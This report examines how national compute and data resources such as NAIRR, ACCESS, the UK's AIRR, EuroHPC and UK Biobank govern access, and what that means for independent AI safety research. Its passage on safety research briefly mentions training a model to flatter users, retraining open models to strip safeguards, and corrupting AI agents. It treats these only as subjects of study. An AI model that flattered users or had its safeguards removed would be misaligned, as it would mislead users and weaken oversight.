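# National research compute and data resources: how access is governed and what they could do for independent AI safety research

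## National research resources and what safety researchers would want from them

National research resources are computers and collections of data that a government or a charity pays for and opens to researchers outside its own staff. Some cost more than one university can spend, and others, such as the health records of half a million people, are too sensitive for every university to collect and protect separately. Since the 1980s, universities have shared supercomputers, which join thousands of processors to work on one problem. AI researchers now apply to use them too, because training a large AI model, or even testing one thoroughly, takes many specialised chips at once. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) argues that the United States needs a national resource because some research questions require more than a single laboratory or institution has. The British government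 acknowledges an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI researchers on its guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

Owners of shared computers give each project an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time. For AI work, the usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one hour of use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funding agency) offers newcomers to the British machines up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which they must use within three months. The offer includes no funding. Spread evenly over the three months, 10,000 GPU-hours would keep between four and five chips running continuously. A project using all 5,448 chips of the largest British machine would use up the same allocation in under two hours. An hour on a new chip usually provides more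 computation than an hour on an old one, so GPU-hour totals from different machines are only roughly comparable.

### The main resources

The US government set up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) specifically for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, leads it and opened a pilot in January 2024. NSF matches researchers with computing time, datasets, models and software from federal agencies, universities and companies, rather than building one central machine. NSF counts over 25 private-sector partners, and Government Executive (2026) names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. In its first two and a half years, the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, by Bruch's count. NSF's figure is over 800 research projects, probably because it leaves out the educators. Two university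 centres, in San Diego and in Austin, Texas, are now turning the pilot into a permanent service with a single web portal. One of NAIRR's four stated goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output, so at least some safety research falls within the programme's purpose.

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two machines. Before the government started it, the largest GPU systems open to British researchers had a few hundred older chips each. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* says it ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, a few months after its launch. The University of Cambridge runs the second machine, Zenith, which replaced Dawn. Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs and, according to Cambridge University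 Hospitals, supported over 350 research projects free of charge. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports a planned sixfold increase in the Cambridge centre's computing power. The government's page *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as hardware partners. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the whole resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

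American researchers had other routes to public supercomputers long before NAIRR. NSF's general allocation programme, ACCESS, grants time on university machines for research in any science. Its catalogue includes Jetstream2, a cloud system on which researchers set up virtual computers as they need them, and the National Research Platform, a cluster that the San Diego centre operates with partner institutions. The Department of Energy owns much bigger machines. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, each have tens of thousands of GPUs, and the department allocates a large part of their time through a yearly competition called INCITE. The winners have typically been physicists, chemists and climate scientists, so an AI safety team would be a newcomer.

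In Europe the corresponding body is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the European Union set up in 2018 and based in Luxembourg. Its board brings together the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Researchers, companies and public bodies anywhere in Europe can apply for time on its supercomputers. In July the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) said it had "already deployed" 12 machines, but it is unclear whether all of them are running. The 12 include Alice Recoque in France, one of two machines it describes as exascale (able to perform a billion billion calculations a second). Slides it presented in January listed Alice Recoque as still in procurement and another machine, Daedalus, as being installed (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026). The Undertaking is also building 19 centres around the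 supercomputers, called "AI factories", that combine computing time with advice, and 13 smaller "antennas" that give other countries remote access to them.

UK Biobank, the fifth case, is a charity that holds data instead of chips. It recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, took measurements and biological samples from them, and obtained their consent to follow their health through their medical records. It has let outside researchers use the data since 2012. UK Biobank now has genome sequences for all 500,000 people and body scans for 90,000. Over 22,000 researchers in more than 60 countries use the data, and they have published more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers. But the service has been mostly inactive this year, because the charity suspended all access on 23 April 2026 after data from its volunteers appeared for sale online. In November it was still turning away new projects,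 but it aimed to accept applications again in late 2026. The University of Manchester's notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, describes the reopening as "staged".

### Safety research and independence

This report discusses two kinds of AI safety research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A typical project might train a small model to flatter its users, then check whether a proposed remedy removes the habit or only hides it. Evaluation research measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, including dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. The two overlap a good deal, since researchers have to measure the result to tell whether a remedy worked. Some of this work already runs on public machines. The University of Bristol's examples of Isambard-AI's use include a study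 of how to train secure AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) and how easily someone can corrupt them.

What an outsider can do with an AI model depends mostly on who holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, look inside it and alter it. Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. One version has about 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, small enough for a portable hard drive. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists 288 gibibytes (about 309 gigabytes) of memory per GPU, so the weights also fit in the memory of a single Zenith GPU. Claude, from the company Anthropic, is a closed model, meaning that outsiders send text to the company's service and receive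 text back, while the weights stay with the company.

Whether a model's weights are open affects which experiments a safety researcher can run. With an open-weight model, she can record the activity inside the network while it answers a question, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards come off, and keep the exact version so that a critic can repeat the experiment years later. With a closed model, she can do these things only as far as the developer allows. The developer can also see her questions, limit how many she asks, and retire the version she studied. However, developers often publish open weights without the training data, and findings about an open model may not hold for a stronger closed one.

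Research is independent here if the developer of the system under study does not control the research questions, methods or publication. This definition applies to one project and one developer at a time. A chip maker that supplies a public supercomputer has no obvious influence over a study of another company's language model, but a company that supplies the resource may also make the system being tested. OpenAI, for example, is a NAIRR partner, and a team that tested an OpenAI model with computing credits from OpenAI would depend on the developer for computing time it needed. The team might still choose its own questions and publish what it liked, so its research would count as independent, but it would be in a weaker position than a team with another source of computing time.

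Outsiders care about this because a company that sells a model has a financial interest in people believing it is safe. If only the company can run the tests, it also decides which results become public. Even an honest company can fund the questions with comfortable answers and postpone the awkward ones. Readers cannot check a result that only the company could reproduce. An outside researcher who relies on a company's goodwill may also lose her access over an unwelcome paper, and she knows this while writing it.

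Counting only fully independent work would exclude much of the best-informed safety research. Developers have the strongest models, often months before the public sees them, and their staff know better than anyone how those models were made. Public compute also comes with conditions. Every AIRR project must take place in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there, and the government justifies the whole resource partly by its plans for economic growth. A researcher who moves from a company's computers to the state's still depends on a sponsor with its own interests, but that sponsor usually doesn't sell the model she is testing.

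### What such research needs

Computing time is the most obvious need, and national resources exist to provide it. Running an open-weight model through thousands of test questions takes GPUs, retraining it takes more, and training a new model from scratch takes by far the most. The largest regular grants on the British machine, Isambard-AI, are for projects that match the government's priorities in AI for science. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists allocations of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours for these projects. The largest allocation would keep about 160 GPUs, roughly 3 per cent of Isambard-AI, running for a year.

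Researchers also need access to the models themselves. Computing time only partly meets this need, because researchers cannot run a closed model unless its developer gives them the weights. They can study some questions by using the developer's service in the ordinary way. Other questions require more, such as a view of the network's internal activity, a copy from before the company added its safeguards, or permission to provoke harmful answers without losing the account. Bruch includes AI models among the resources that the new NAIRR centre will bring together for researchers, but including a model does not by itself determine how much access researchers will have to it.

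The third need is data on how people use the models. A laboratory test can establish that a model will give dangerous medical advice when asked in a certain way, but not how often real users ask that way or what they do with the answer. Developers hold the records that could settle this, and those records contain private conversations. Totals and averages are fairly easy to publish, but many questions require participant-level data (one record per person), which remain sensitive even after de-identification, the removal of names and other direct identifiers. None of the four computing programmes has such records, because they provide only computing power for questions their users bring.

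Engineering help probably deserves more attention than it gets compared with the other resources. A program that works on one chip may need changes to work on a hundred, and a small academic group may have nobody who knows how to make them. In *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education*, a talk on ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot, Deems (2026) discussed the staff near the start, including the electricians and the plumbers who maintain the liquid cooling. The new NAIRR centre will offer training, documentation and user support. EuroHPC's AI factories provide free advice tailored to each client, but EuroHPC describes those clients as start-ups and small companies, so a university safety group is not quite the intended client.

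Public programmes can thus supply computing time and engineers largely on their own authority. They need the developers' cooperation, or a law that compels it, to provide access to closed models and usage data.

### Why a health database belongs in the comparison

Unlike GPU-hours, which are gone once used, model weights and conversation records are files that a recipient can copy and pass on, and the owner cannot recall every copy. The computing programmes have little experience with this problem. UK Biobank has more than any of them, having tried both of the obvious ways to share sensitive files with very large numbers of people, sending out copies and bringing users to the original. UK Biobank (2026) records that over 12 years it sent de-identified data on its volunteers to tens of thousands of researchers, working on several thousand projects around the world, under contracts that required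 them to keep the data secure and delete them at the end. In 2024 it began requiring most researchers to work on the data inside its own online platform.

The comparison with UK Biobank fits usage data best, because both contain records about people who could be harmed if they were identified. It fits model weights less well. A stolen health record harms the person it describes, whereas stolen weights can harm people who had nothing to do with the model, and removing names from the weights does not make them safer. UK Biobank's volunteers also agreed to research from the start, while users of a commercial chatbot may not have given comparable consent.

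## Who pays for the machines and who supplies them

NAIRR began as a plan for a service that taxpayers would fund almost entirely. In 2020 Congress instructed NSF, together with the White House science office, to set up the NAIRR Task Force. Its 12 members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations, published their design in January 2023 as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*. They estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

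### The Task Force's plan

The Task Force wrote that NAIRR "must primarily be sustained through Federal investment", with fees only for researchers who wanted more than a free basic amount. Of the total, $2.25 billion, or $375 million a year, would go to the organisations that supplied computers, data and software. Running the service would take about $60 million a year, and an outside evaluator another $5 million.

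The members based their cost estimate on one federal agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021, when about 19,000 people used its machines and wanted more computing time than it could provide. Meeting all of that demand would have cost over $1 billion, or about $53 million for every 1,000 users. The members then added money for data, software and training, and allowed for fast growth in the number of AI researchers.

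The Task Force expected running the machines to cost more than buying them. It capped each supplier's award at $200 million over six years, with $90 million for hardware and $110 million for staff, power and maintenance. On those proportions, a company that donated a machine would cover less than half of its six-year cost. AI hardware also ages quickly, so the Task Force wanted a new round of awards, worth $750 million, every two years.

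At full size, the resource would have offered 140 to 180 million hours a year on computers with four GPUs each, or 560 to 720 million GPU-hours. That is 12 to 15 times what Isambard-AI, the largest British machine, could supply by running nonstop (about 48 million GPU-hours a year), though the planned resource would probably have used slower chips.

A majority of the Task Force wanted NSF to house the programme, but no single agency would control it. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction and choose the suppliers. An office of eight to ten federal staff would oversee an independent operator outside government, which would run the service day to day. Four boards would advise the operator on science, technology, ethics and users' needs. There would be at least 18 suppliers, and researchers would reach all of them through one web portal with one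 login.

The plan also covered civil rights and security. The ethics board would help the operator assess proposed projects and datasets for risks to privacy and civil liberties, and every user would retake a training course each year. A public register would list each project's team, questions and methods. The system would have an open zone for ordinary work and a secure zone for legally protected data. The secure zone would be a secure research environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away. The Task Force based the rules on the Five Safes, a framework for judging data access by its projects, people, data, settings and outputs.

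All this depended on Congress, which in the Task Force's timetable would authorise and fund the resource in 2023.

### The CREATE AI Act

Members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR, in July 2023. Committees in both chambers had approved it by September 2024, Axios (2024) reported, but it never became law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. Four senators introduced their own version on 29 April 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

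On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to none. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB2385*, showed no further step by early September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. The House then left Washington until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of December expires, and its sponsors have to start again. The 2024 version also had support in committee, so a lack of it has not been the obstacle.

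The Task Force had treated donations as a supplement to a federal budget, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), as introduced, authorises no particular sum. Its funding section, new in 2025, is a single sentence that allows NAIRR to accept cash, services and property from the private sector "to the maximum extent practicable". The sponsors wanted to avoid massive new federal spending, according to *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) from CRA, an association of computing researchers. MeriTalk describes the House version as relying on donations from industry and federal agencies instead of new appropriations. That may be slightly too strong, because the bill also provides for a free tier of access "based on appropriated funds".

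Safety researchers would still gain something from the bill. It requires NAIRR to give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects mainly about safety, security, privacy, ethics, trustworthiness or related matters of public interest, and to prioritize those projects when demand exceeds supply. It also makes the testing and evaluation of AI systems one of NAIRR's four purposes. But the bill doesn't specify the percentage, and the list of topics is so broad that NAIRR could meet the requirement without supporting any alignment research. In June the committee replaced the original text, calling the changes "conforming and technical".

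Congress could also write NAIRR into law through a separate draft framework for AI, which would override state AI laws as well, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would tie the NAIRR proposal, which has almost no opponents, to the override of state laws, which has many.

### A pilot on borrowed machines

The Task Force had suggested a temporary pilot in which NSF would open existing machines to AI researchers for a year or two, until the full service was ready. President Biden ordered a pilot in 2023, and without a law to establish the full service, the pilot became the programme.

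The first 35 projects ran entirely on public machines. MeriTalk reported that 27 went to NSF-funded computers and eight to Department of Energy systems, and that their subjects included the safety and security of language models. NSF's director said at the time that the pilot lacked the resources to support all 50 projects that had passed review. Company resources became available in the second round.

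Most companies contributed in kind, giving computing time, credits or services instead of money. NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* pledges $30 million of technology over two years, and FedScoop reported that $24 million of this was computing time. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) promises $20 million in credits for the company's cloud service, Azure, along with access to leading models. A later partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, agreed to give NSF one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Isambard-AI, running at full capacity, would use a million GPU-hours in under eight days.

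These amounts would be useful to a single laboratory but are small for a country. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that federal agencies were expected to contribute tens of millions of dollars over the two years, and the private sector a similar sum. If Microsoft's credits also covered two years, the two largest announced gifts came to $25 million a year, about 7 per cent of what the Task Force wanted to spend on resources. The gifts probably cost the companies less than their stated dollar values, because lending out a chip that would otherwise sit idle costs little.

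President Trump revoked Biden's order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still running. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed a permanent operation, and NSF invited bids for one that September. The pilot has now run for most of a year past its original end date, which Government Executive gives as January 2026.

### What $35 million pays for

San Diego's supercomputer centre won the award for the NAIRR Operations Center on 1 September 2026, with its counterpart in Texas as partner. Bruch reports that the Operations Center will receive $35 million over five years. The money pays for the portal, help for users, and staff who coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources. The Operations Center will also set up a user forum with an elected chair.

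NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars the centre from using the award to carry out its own research projects, buy or run the computers on which researchers do their projects, or hold competitions to select new resources. A safety researcher who needs 100,000 GPU-hours therefore gets a better website and someone to answer her questions, but the award does not supply any of the hours.

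The new centre's annual budget is about 12 per cent of what the Task Force budgeted for the operator, which was about $60 million a year for roughly the same work. It is also less than the $10 million a year the Task Force wanted just for the portal and for linking suppliers together. Comparing the centre's $35 million with the Task Force's full $2.6 billion would be unfair, because most of the larger sum was for resources.

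The real gap is somewhat narrower, because other teams, on separate NSF funding, still handle the pilot's allocations and much of its user support. The centre has a year to propose how it would take over their work. NSF also pays for computers and data through other programmes, including new regional AI hubs, and expects the centre to coordinate with them. Still, NAIRR has no dedicated fund for machines on the scale the Task Force proposed. Its capacity depends on what agencies buy for other reasons and what companies choose to give. The $35 million is an upper limit. NSF will review the centre after two years, and later payments depend on its performance and available funds.

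### The British alternative

The British government buys its machines and has committed over £1 billion to expanding the AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. A supercomputer is called exascale when it reaches one exaFLOPS, but AI exaFLOPS count the fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use, which gives much larger totals than the usual measure for scientific supercomputers. Spread over five years, the commitment comes to at least £200 million a year. That is more than half the yearly amount the Task Force wanted for American resources, and Britain has about a fifth of the US population.

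When companies such as HPE, Nvidia and AMD sell equipment to the AIRR, control passes to the government, which also reserves some of the capacity for its own needs. Once a machine is running in Bristol or Cambridge, its maker has no say in who uses it. The maker may still be needed for repairs and software, but it cannot take back the chips if it objects to a researcher's paper.

Governments can also rent computing power. The Task Force wanted NAIRR's operator to negotiate discounts with commercial cloud companies, and it cited CloudBank, an NSF portal through which researchers already used Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Renting gives researchers the newest chips quickly and saves the state from building a data centre. But the state owns no hardware when the contract ends, and all four companies develop their own AI models. A paying customer is at least in a stronger position than someone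 who accepts computing power as a gift, because it can enforce a contract.

Public-private partnerships range from sharing a building to the state using part of a machine that a company owns. A safety researcher mainly needs to know who approves the users. If Britain met its 2030 target partly with rented or company-owned capacity and officials still approved the users, she might notice no difference until the contract came up for renewal.

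### What donors could control

When the pilot launched, NSF listed 25 outside partners. They included most of the American companies whose models a safety researcher would want to test, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The list also included Amazon's cloud division and the chip makers NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and SambaNova. Some partners had no commercial model to protect, such as EleutherAI, a non-profit group that publishes open models.

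Donors can influence research before anyone applies, by deciding what to give and for what uses. FedScoop reported that some companies, including OpenAI, tied their contributions to specific uses. Such conditions could help or hinder safety research, since a company can reserve its gift for safety work or for another field, such as medicine. Donors can also give credits for querying their own models, a form of access that no public machine can replace.

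Donors also have some part in deciding who gets their resources. NSF's call for bids describes the partners' technical representatives as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization of their respective resources". This could mean only that an engineer sets up accounts and checks that a project suits the hardware, or it could mean that an employee of a model developer reads a proposal to break that developer's safeguards. NSF doesn't mention a veto, but a donor might be able to avoid a project it didn't want by calling it technically unsuitable and leaving NSF to place it elsewhere.

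A company that wants to leave can let its pledge expire, as NVIDIA could after two years. There is little sign so far that many partners are leaving. NSF counted 28 private and non-profit partners in September 2025 and "over 25" a year later, although these counts don't show how much each partner still gives. The House bill, as introduced, would do little to protect researchers who rely on these donations, because it sets no limits on the conditions donors may attach and requires NAIRR to publish only the categories of its sources.

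The agreement behind each gift therefore matters more than its dollar value. A team that plans to test a donor's product needs to know whether it may publish without the donor's consent, whether the terms of use forbid the test, and how much notice the donor must give before cutting off access. For work on open-weight models, NSF could avoid most of these problems by placing the team on a public machine or on equipment from a company with no stake in the result. It placed the first 35 projects that way because it had no alternative. This approach does not help much with closed models.

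### Is donated computing worth having?

Critics of NAIRR have objected to its reliance on large technology companies since the early planning. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of those companies, was among the first. They worry that a programme meant to spread access to AI could leave the same few companies stronger. A student who learns on one company's cloud writes code for that cloud, and moving it later takes work, so a free trial can turn into years of paid use. The company also gets to know promising researchers early. The Task Force itself suggested that partners might contribute resources in exchange for recruitment opportunities, access to NAIRR, or the chance to learn from its users' findings.

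Congress may also feel less pressure to pay for public machines while companies lend theirs, and the House bill's sponsors used much the same reasoning to argue for the bill. A research community that depends on a handful of companies may then hesitate to support rules that those companies oppose. This is harder to demonstrate than the effort of moving code, and it is not known how many NAIRR researchers have held back for this reason.

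Supporters reply that pooled donations provide resources that no agency could buy. Katie Antypas, who directs NSF's office for research computing, called the partners' contributions "critical" when NSF announced the call for bids. The pilot started within months of Biden's order, without waiting for Congress, and its second round could draw on a dozen outside partners. A single agency would have struggled to negotiate purchases from all of them in that time, and few agencies could have justified buying experimental chips from several small makers just to let researchers try them.

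The reply is right about closed models and unusual hardware but much weaker for ordinary GPU time. NVIDIA and Microsoft together pledged $50 million, a quarter of the largest single award that the Task Force proposed, and the British government spent £36 million on one upgrade in Cambridge. An agency with the budget could buy that computing on the open market without any obligation to a donor. Donated GPU-hours substitute for scarce public money, and a safety researcher should take them when the donor has no stake in her results. She has more reason to want public machines for work that might embarrass a donor.

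Public funding can also be withdrawn. In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, judged them too concerned with diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Government Executive, the cancelled grants included funding for work on detecting deepfakes.

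## Who may apply, for what purpose and on what terms

Public computing programmes give access to organisations, and to individuals only through them. A researcher's eligibility depends less on her record than on whether an employer in the right country will vouch for her. Universities rarely notice this requirement, but it can be an obstacle in AI safety, where some of the research comes from small charities and people living on short personal grants.

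Three hypothetical applicants show how much eligibility matters: a university group that does alignment research, a non-profit whose six staff test models for dangerous abilities, and a self-employed researcher who lives outside the country that owns the machine.

### Who may lead a project

ACCESS, the general American programme, accepts projects with or without funding, from any source. A project's leader must be based in the United States, be at least a graduate student, and belong to a university, non-profit, federally funded research centre, military academy or company. Graduate students can lead only the two smallest kinds of project, and they need a signed letter from their adviser, according to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*.

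ACCESS stopped admitting people without an employer in September 2025 to comply with new NSF guidance, according to its *Important update* (2025). Retired and self-employed scientists can no longer lead a project or join someone else's. Every user needs an email address from their own institution, and one Gmail address on the team blocks all new requests from the project.

NAIRR is stricter about location. The project leader and every other user must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). Only a few of the resources require citizenship. Non-profits of any size qualify. So do start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne supercomputing centre (ALCF). ACCESS is more open to researchers abroad. A researcher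 employed in Toronto, for example, can join an ACCESS project, subject to security checks, as long as its American leader has a real part in the research.

In Britain, the leader of an AIRR project needs a contract with their organisation that outlasts the project. Under UKRI guidance from November 2025, eligible organisations include universities, NHS bodies, charities, non-profits and UK-registered businesses of any size. A non-profit evaluator therefore qualifies, but only research organisations may do what UKRI classes as fundamental research. An evaluator without that status has to present its work as a feasibility study, industrial research or experimental development.

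The evaluator must then share the project's cost, because free computing counts as a state subsidy. For a small organisation doing a feasibility study or industrial research, the computing award can make up at most 70 per cent of the project's total eligible costs. If, for example, a GPU-hour were worth £2, an award of 10,000 GPU-hours would be worth £20,000. The project would have to cost at least £28,600, and the evaluator would have to find £8,600 of that. If UKRI classed the work as experimental development, the limit would be 45 per cent and the evaluator's share would rise to £24,400. Universities are exempt from cost sharing. An evaluator with paid programmers can probably cover its share with salaries it already pays, but a group of volunteers could not.

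EuroHPC also grants computing time to organisations. Its 2025 calls were open to universities, public bodies and companies in the EU or in countries associated with the EU's research and digital programmes, and the project leader had to work for an eligible organisation.

| Programme | University alignment group | Small non-profit evaluator | Self-employed researcher abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Yes, if in the US | Yes, if in the US | No |
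| ACCESS | Yes, if in the US | Yes, if in the US | No, not even as a team member |
| AIRR | Yes, if in the UK | Yes, if in the UK, but it must usually share the cost | No |
| EuroHPC | Yes, if in an eligible country | Probably, if in an eligible country | No, unless an eligible organisation employs her |

The researcher abroad is ineligible for all of these resources, regardless of the quality of her work. Her best chance is to find an employer. A post at a Canadian university would let her join an American colleague's ACCESS project, though she still could not lead one or use NAIRR. If she moved to Britain, she could register a company, give herself a contract and apply to AIRR as a business. This suggests that eligibility under the British rule depends as much on paperwork as on who the applicant is.

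Programmes have decent reasons to require that a researcher have an employer. The employer can confirm her identity, discipline her if she misuses the machine, and answer queries after she has moved on. But a university with no previous connection to her could do most of this for a modest fee, and a programme that wanted independent safety researchers could pay a few institutions to act as hosts. Hosting would help people within the country, but to admit someone abroad, the programme would also have to relax its rule on where the work takes place.

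### Small requests and large ones

All these programmes require more paperwork for larger requests. A carelessly planned large project can displace several good ones, but the few thousand GPU-hours wasted by a small one may be worth less than the time a panel would spend reading the proposal.

ACCESS has four levels of allocation and grants the first three in credits, which researchers exchange for computing time at rates that vary by machine. ACCESS's *Use credits* lists limits of 400,000 credits for Explore, 1.5 million for Discover and 3 million for Accelerate. Maximize, the largest level, has no overall limit. Explore applicants write an abstract, while Maximize applicants write up to ten pages, add performance measurements for their code, and explain why they cannot use other machines.

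| Route | Maximum size | Main document | Published timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | Abstract | Typically within two weeks, often one day |
| ACCESS Discover | 1.5 million credits | One page | Typically within two weeks, often one day |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 3 million credits | Three pages | Typically within two weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | No overall limit | Ten pages | Two rounds a year |
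| NAIRR Start-Up | A small fixed amount, for up to three months | Online form, optional page | Review within two weeks |
| NAIRR full request | No set limit, for up to 12 months | Three pages | Decision within three months |
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours, for three months | Form and written answers | Access in about one month |
| AIRR Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours, for three months | Form and written answers | Access within two weeks |

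The small American requests are processed quickly. Deems, who used to run ACCESS allocations, gives a median of 0.65 days from request to decision in 2024, and an approval rate of 91 per cent. A typical project first used a machine about nine days after applying, compared with nearly 13 in 2022. Approval doesn't guarantee any particular machine, because each operator can still refuse or reduce an exchange of credits.

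ACCESS can be generous at the start because it withholds half the credits until the researcher submits a progress report. UKRI did something similar on a British route for mid-sized awards that closed in January 2026. It expected applicants to have already used a small award. If they had not, it treated the first month as a trial and released the full hours only once the project had proved workable.

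Large requests are slow mainly because the programmes compare them with one another in rounds. The next Maximize window runs from 15 December 2026 to 31 January 2027, for projects that start on 1 April. A safety group that finds a worrying behaviour in a new model in February would miss that round. If ACCESS keeps to this year's calendar, the group could not start before October, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

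NAIRR's full requests fall in between, at six to eight weeks by Deems's estimate. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and much of what they check is arithmetic. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes an example of a weak request, for 18,000 hours on computers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants based this on earlier experiments of 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours each but left out how many they planned, and they would have needed at least 36 to use the allocation. A request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent lists 200 training runs by task and takes the time per run from the team's published work.

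Another request they call excellent is for $16,000 of access to an OpenAI model, with no chips, for a public data service. An evaluator would request queries to a closed model in roughly the same way. The slide is meant to teach applicants to show their calculations, but it gives the monthly cost as $1,335, while the quantities and prices beside it come to $1,375.

The two small British routes differ mostly in whom they serve. Gateway is for newcomers and for testing code, and a member of the joint UKRI and government team gives each application a light review, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. UKRI reserves Rapid Access for small and medium-sized businesses developing unlaunched AI products. A start-up building a chatbot can therefore get twice as many hours as a charity that wants to test chatbots, in about half the time. To use Rapid Access, the charity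 would need a company registration number, which it might have, and would have to describe its tests as an early-stage product.

The British scheme also has a gap for university groups between 15,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours. Gateway users who have used over 90 per cent of their hours can ask for half as many again, which brings the total to 15,000. The next step is the open access call, which starts at 50,000 GPU-hours, needs a leader of lecturer rank or above and, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, involves peer review by other applicants. A group that needs 30,000 hours can submit several Gateway applications, since UKRI sets no limit on their number, but each must stand alone as a project, so splitting one experiment into three would be awkward and arguably against the rules.

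EuroHPC similarly distinguishes between science and business. In 2025 it opened application routes through its AI factories for companies, mainly start-ups and small firms, with decisions in days. University groups applied through its scientific calls, where small development projects needed only a technical check and the largest projects went through full peer review.

### What users owe in return

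None of the computing programmes charges university users, but all set conditions. NAIRR users must make their results openly available and submit short progress reports and a final one. NAIRR also publishes each project leader's name and institution online, along with the project's title and abstract. ACCESS publishes the same details but keeps proposals and reviews confidential, and it requires a final report and an acknowledgement in any publication. EuroHPC projects must also submit a final report. In Britain, users accept UKRI's terms by logging in to the machine.

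The programmes do not fund research costs. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to have their own funding for the research. A non-profit evaluator therefore needs another source of money for salaries from the start, even if its compute is free.

A duty to publish helps most safety researchers because it protects them from anyone who wants to suppress their work, but it can be a problem for evaluators. A team that measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may have good reason to withhold the test questions and the most dangerous answers, and a strict reading of NAIRR's rule leaves little room for that. The team could probably satisfy reviewers by publishing its methods and total scores, but it should settle this before it starts.

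Developers sometimes let outsiders test a model before release on condition that they keep the details private. ACCESS does not support confidential or proprietary work, so an evaluator under such an agreement could not use ACCESS machines for that project. She may have to choose between early access to a closed model and free public computing.

After peer review, a NAIRR committee with a representative from every supplier, including the companies, matches successful projects to resources. Dahan and colleagues note that applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the other partners. This option is important for independence because a team planning to break the safeguards on a donor's open-weight model can keep its proposal from the donor's staff, at least until NAIRR publishes the abstract. It does not help teams that want to test a donor's closed model.

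British users of the largest awards accept that UKRI and the government may pause their access to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs, though both promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

### UK Biobank's purpose test

Unlike ACCESS, UK Biobank considers what the research is for. It admits "health-related research in the public interest", and university and commercial researchers anywhere in the world could apply on that basis until the charity closed to new projects this year. Their institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement. Reviewers can usually tell whether a project concerns health, but public interest is harder to judge because it depends on who benefits, who might lose, and how far ahead the reviewer looks.

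In November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data several times between 2020 and 2023 with companies serving the insurance industry, for work that included tools to predict a person's risk of chronic disease. UK Biobank had assured volunteers in its early publicity that insurers would not get their data. It replied that the companies had received only de-identified data, for approved health research, and that its assurance applied to information about identifiable people.

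Both sides had a point. Predicting disease is plainly health-related, and a company could argue that better predictions lead to earlier treatment. A reviewer who saw a sound scientific plan and no names in the data had grounds to approve it. But a volunteer who had read that insurers would be kept out may have worried that they would learn to charge people like her more. She was probably not thinking about de-identification, which would not prevent this, because insurers can learn it from statistics without knowing who she is.

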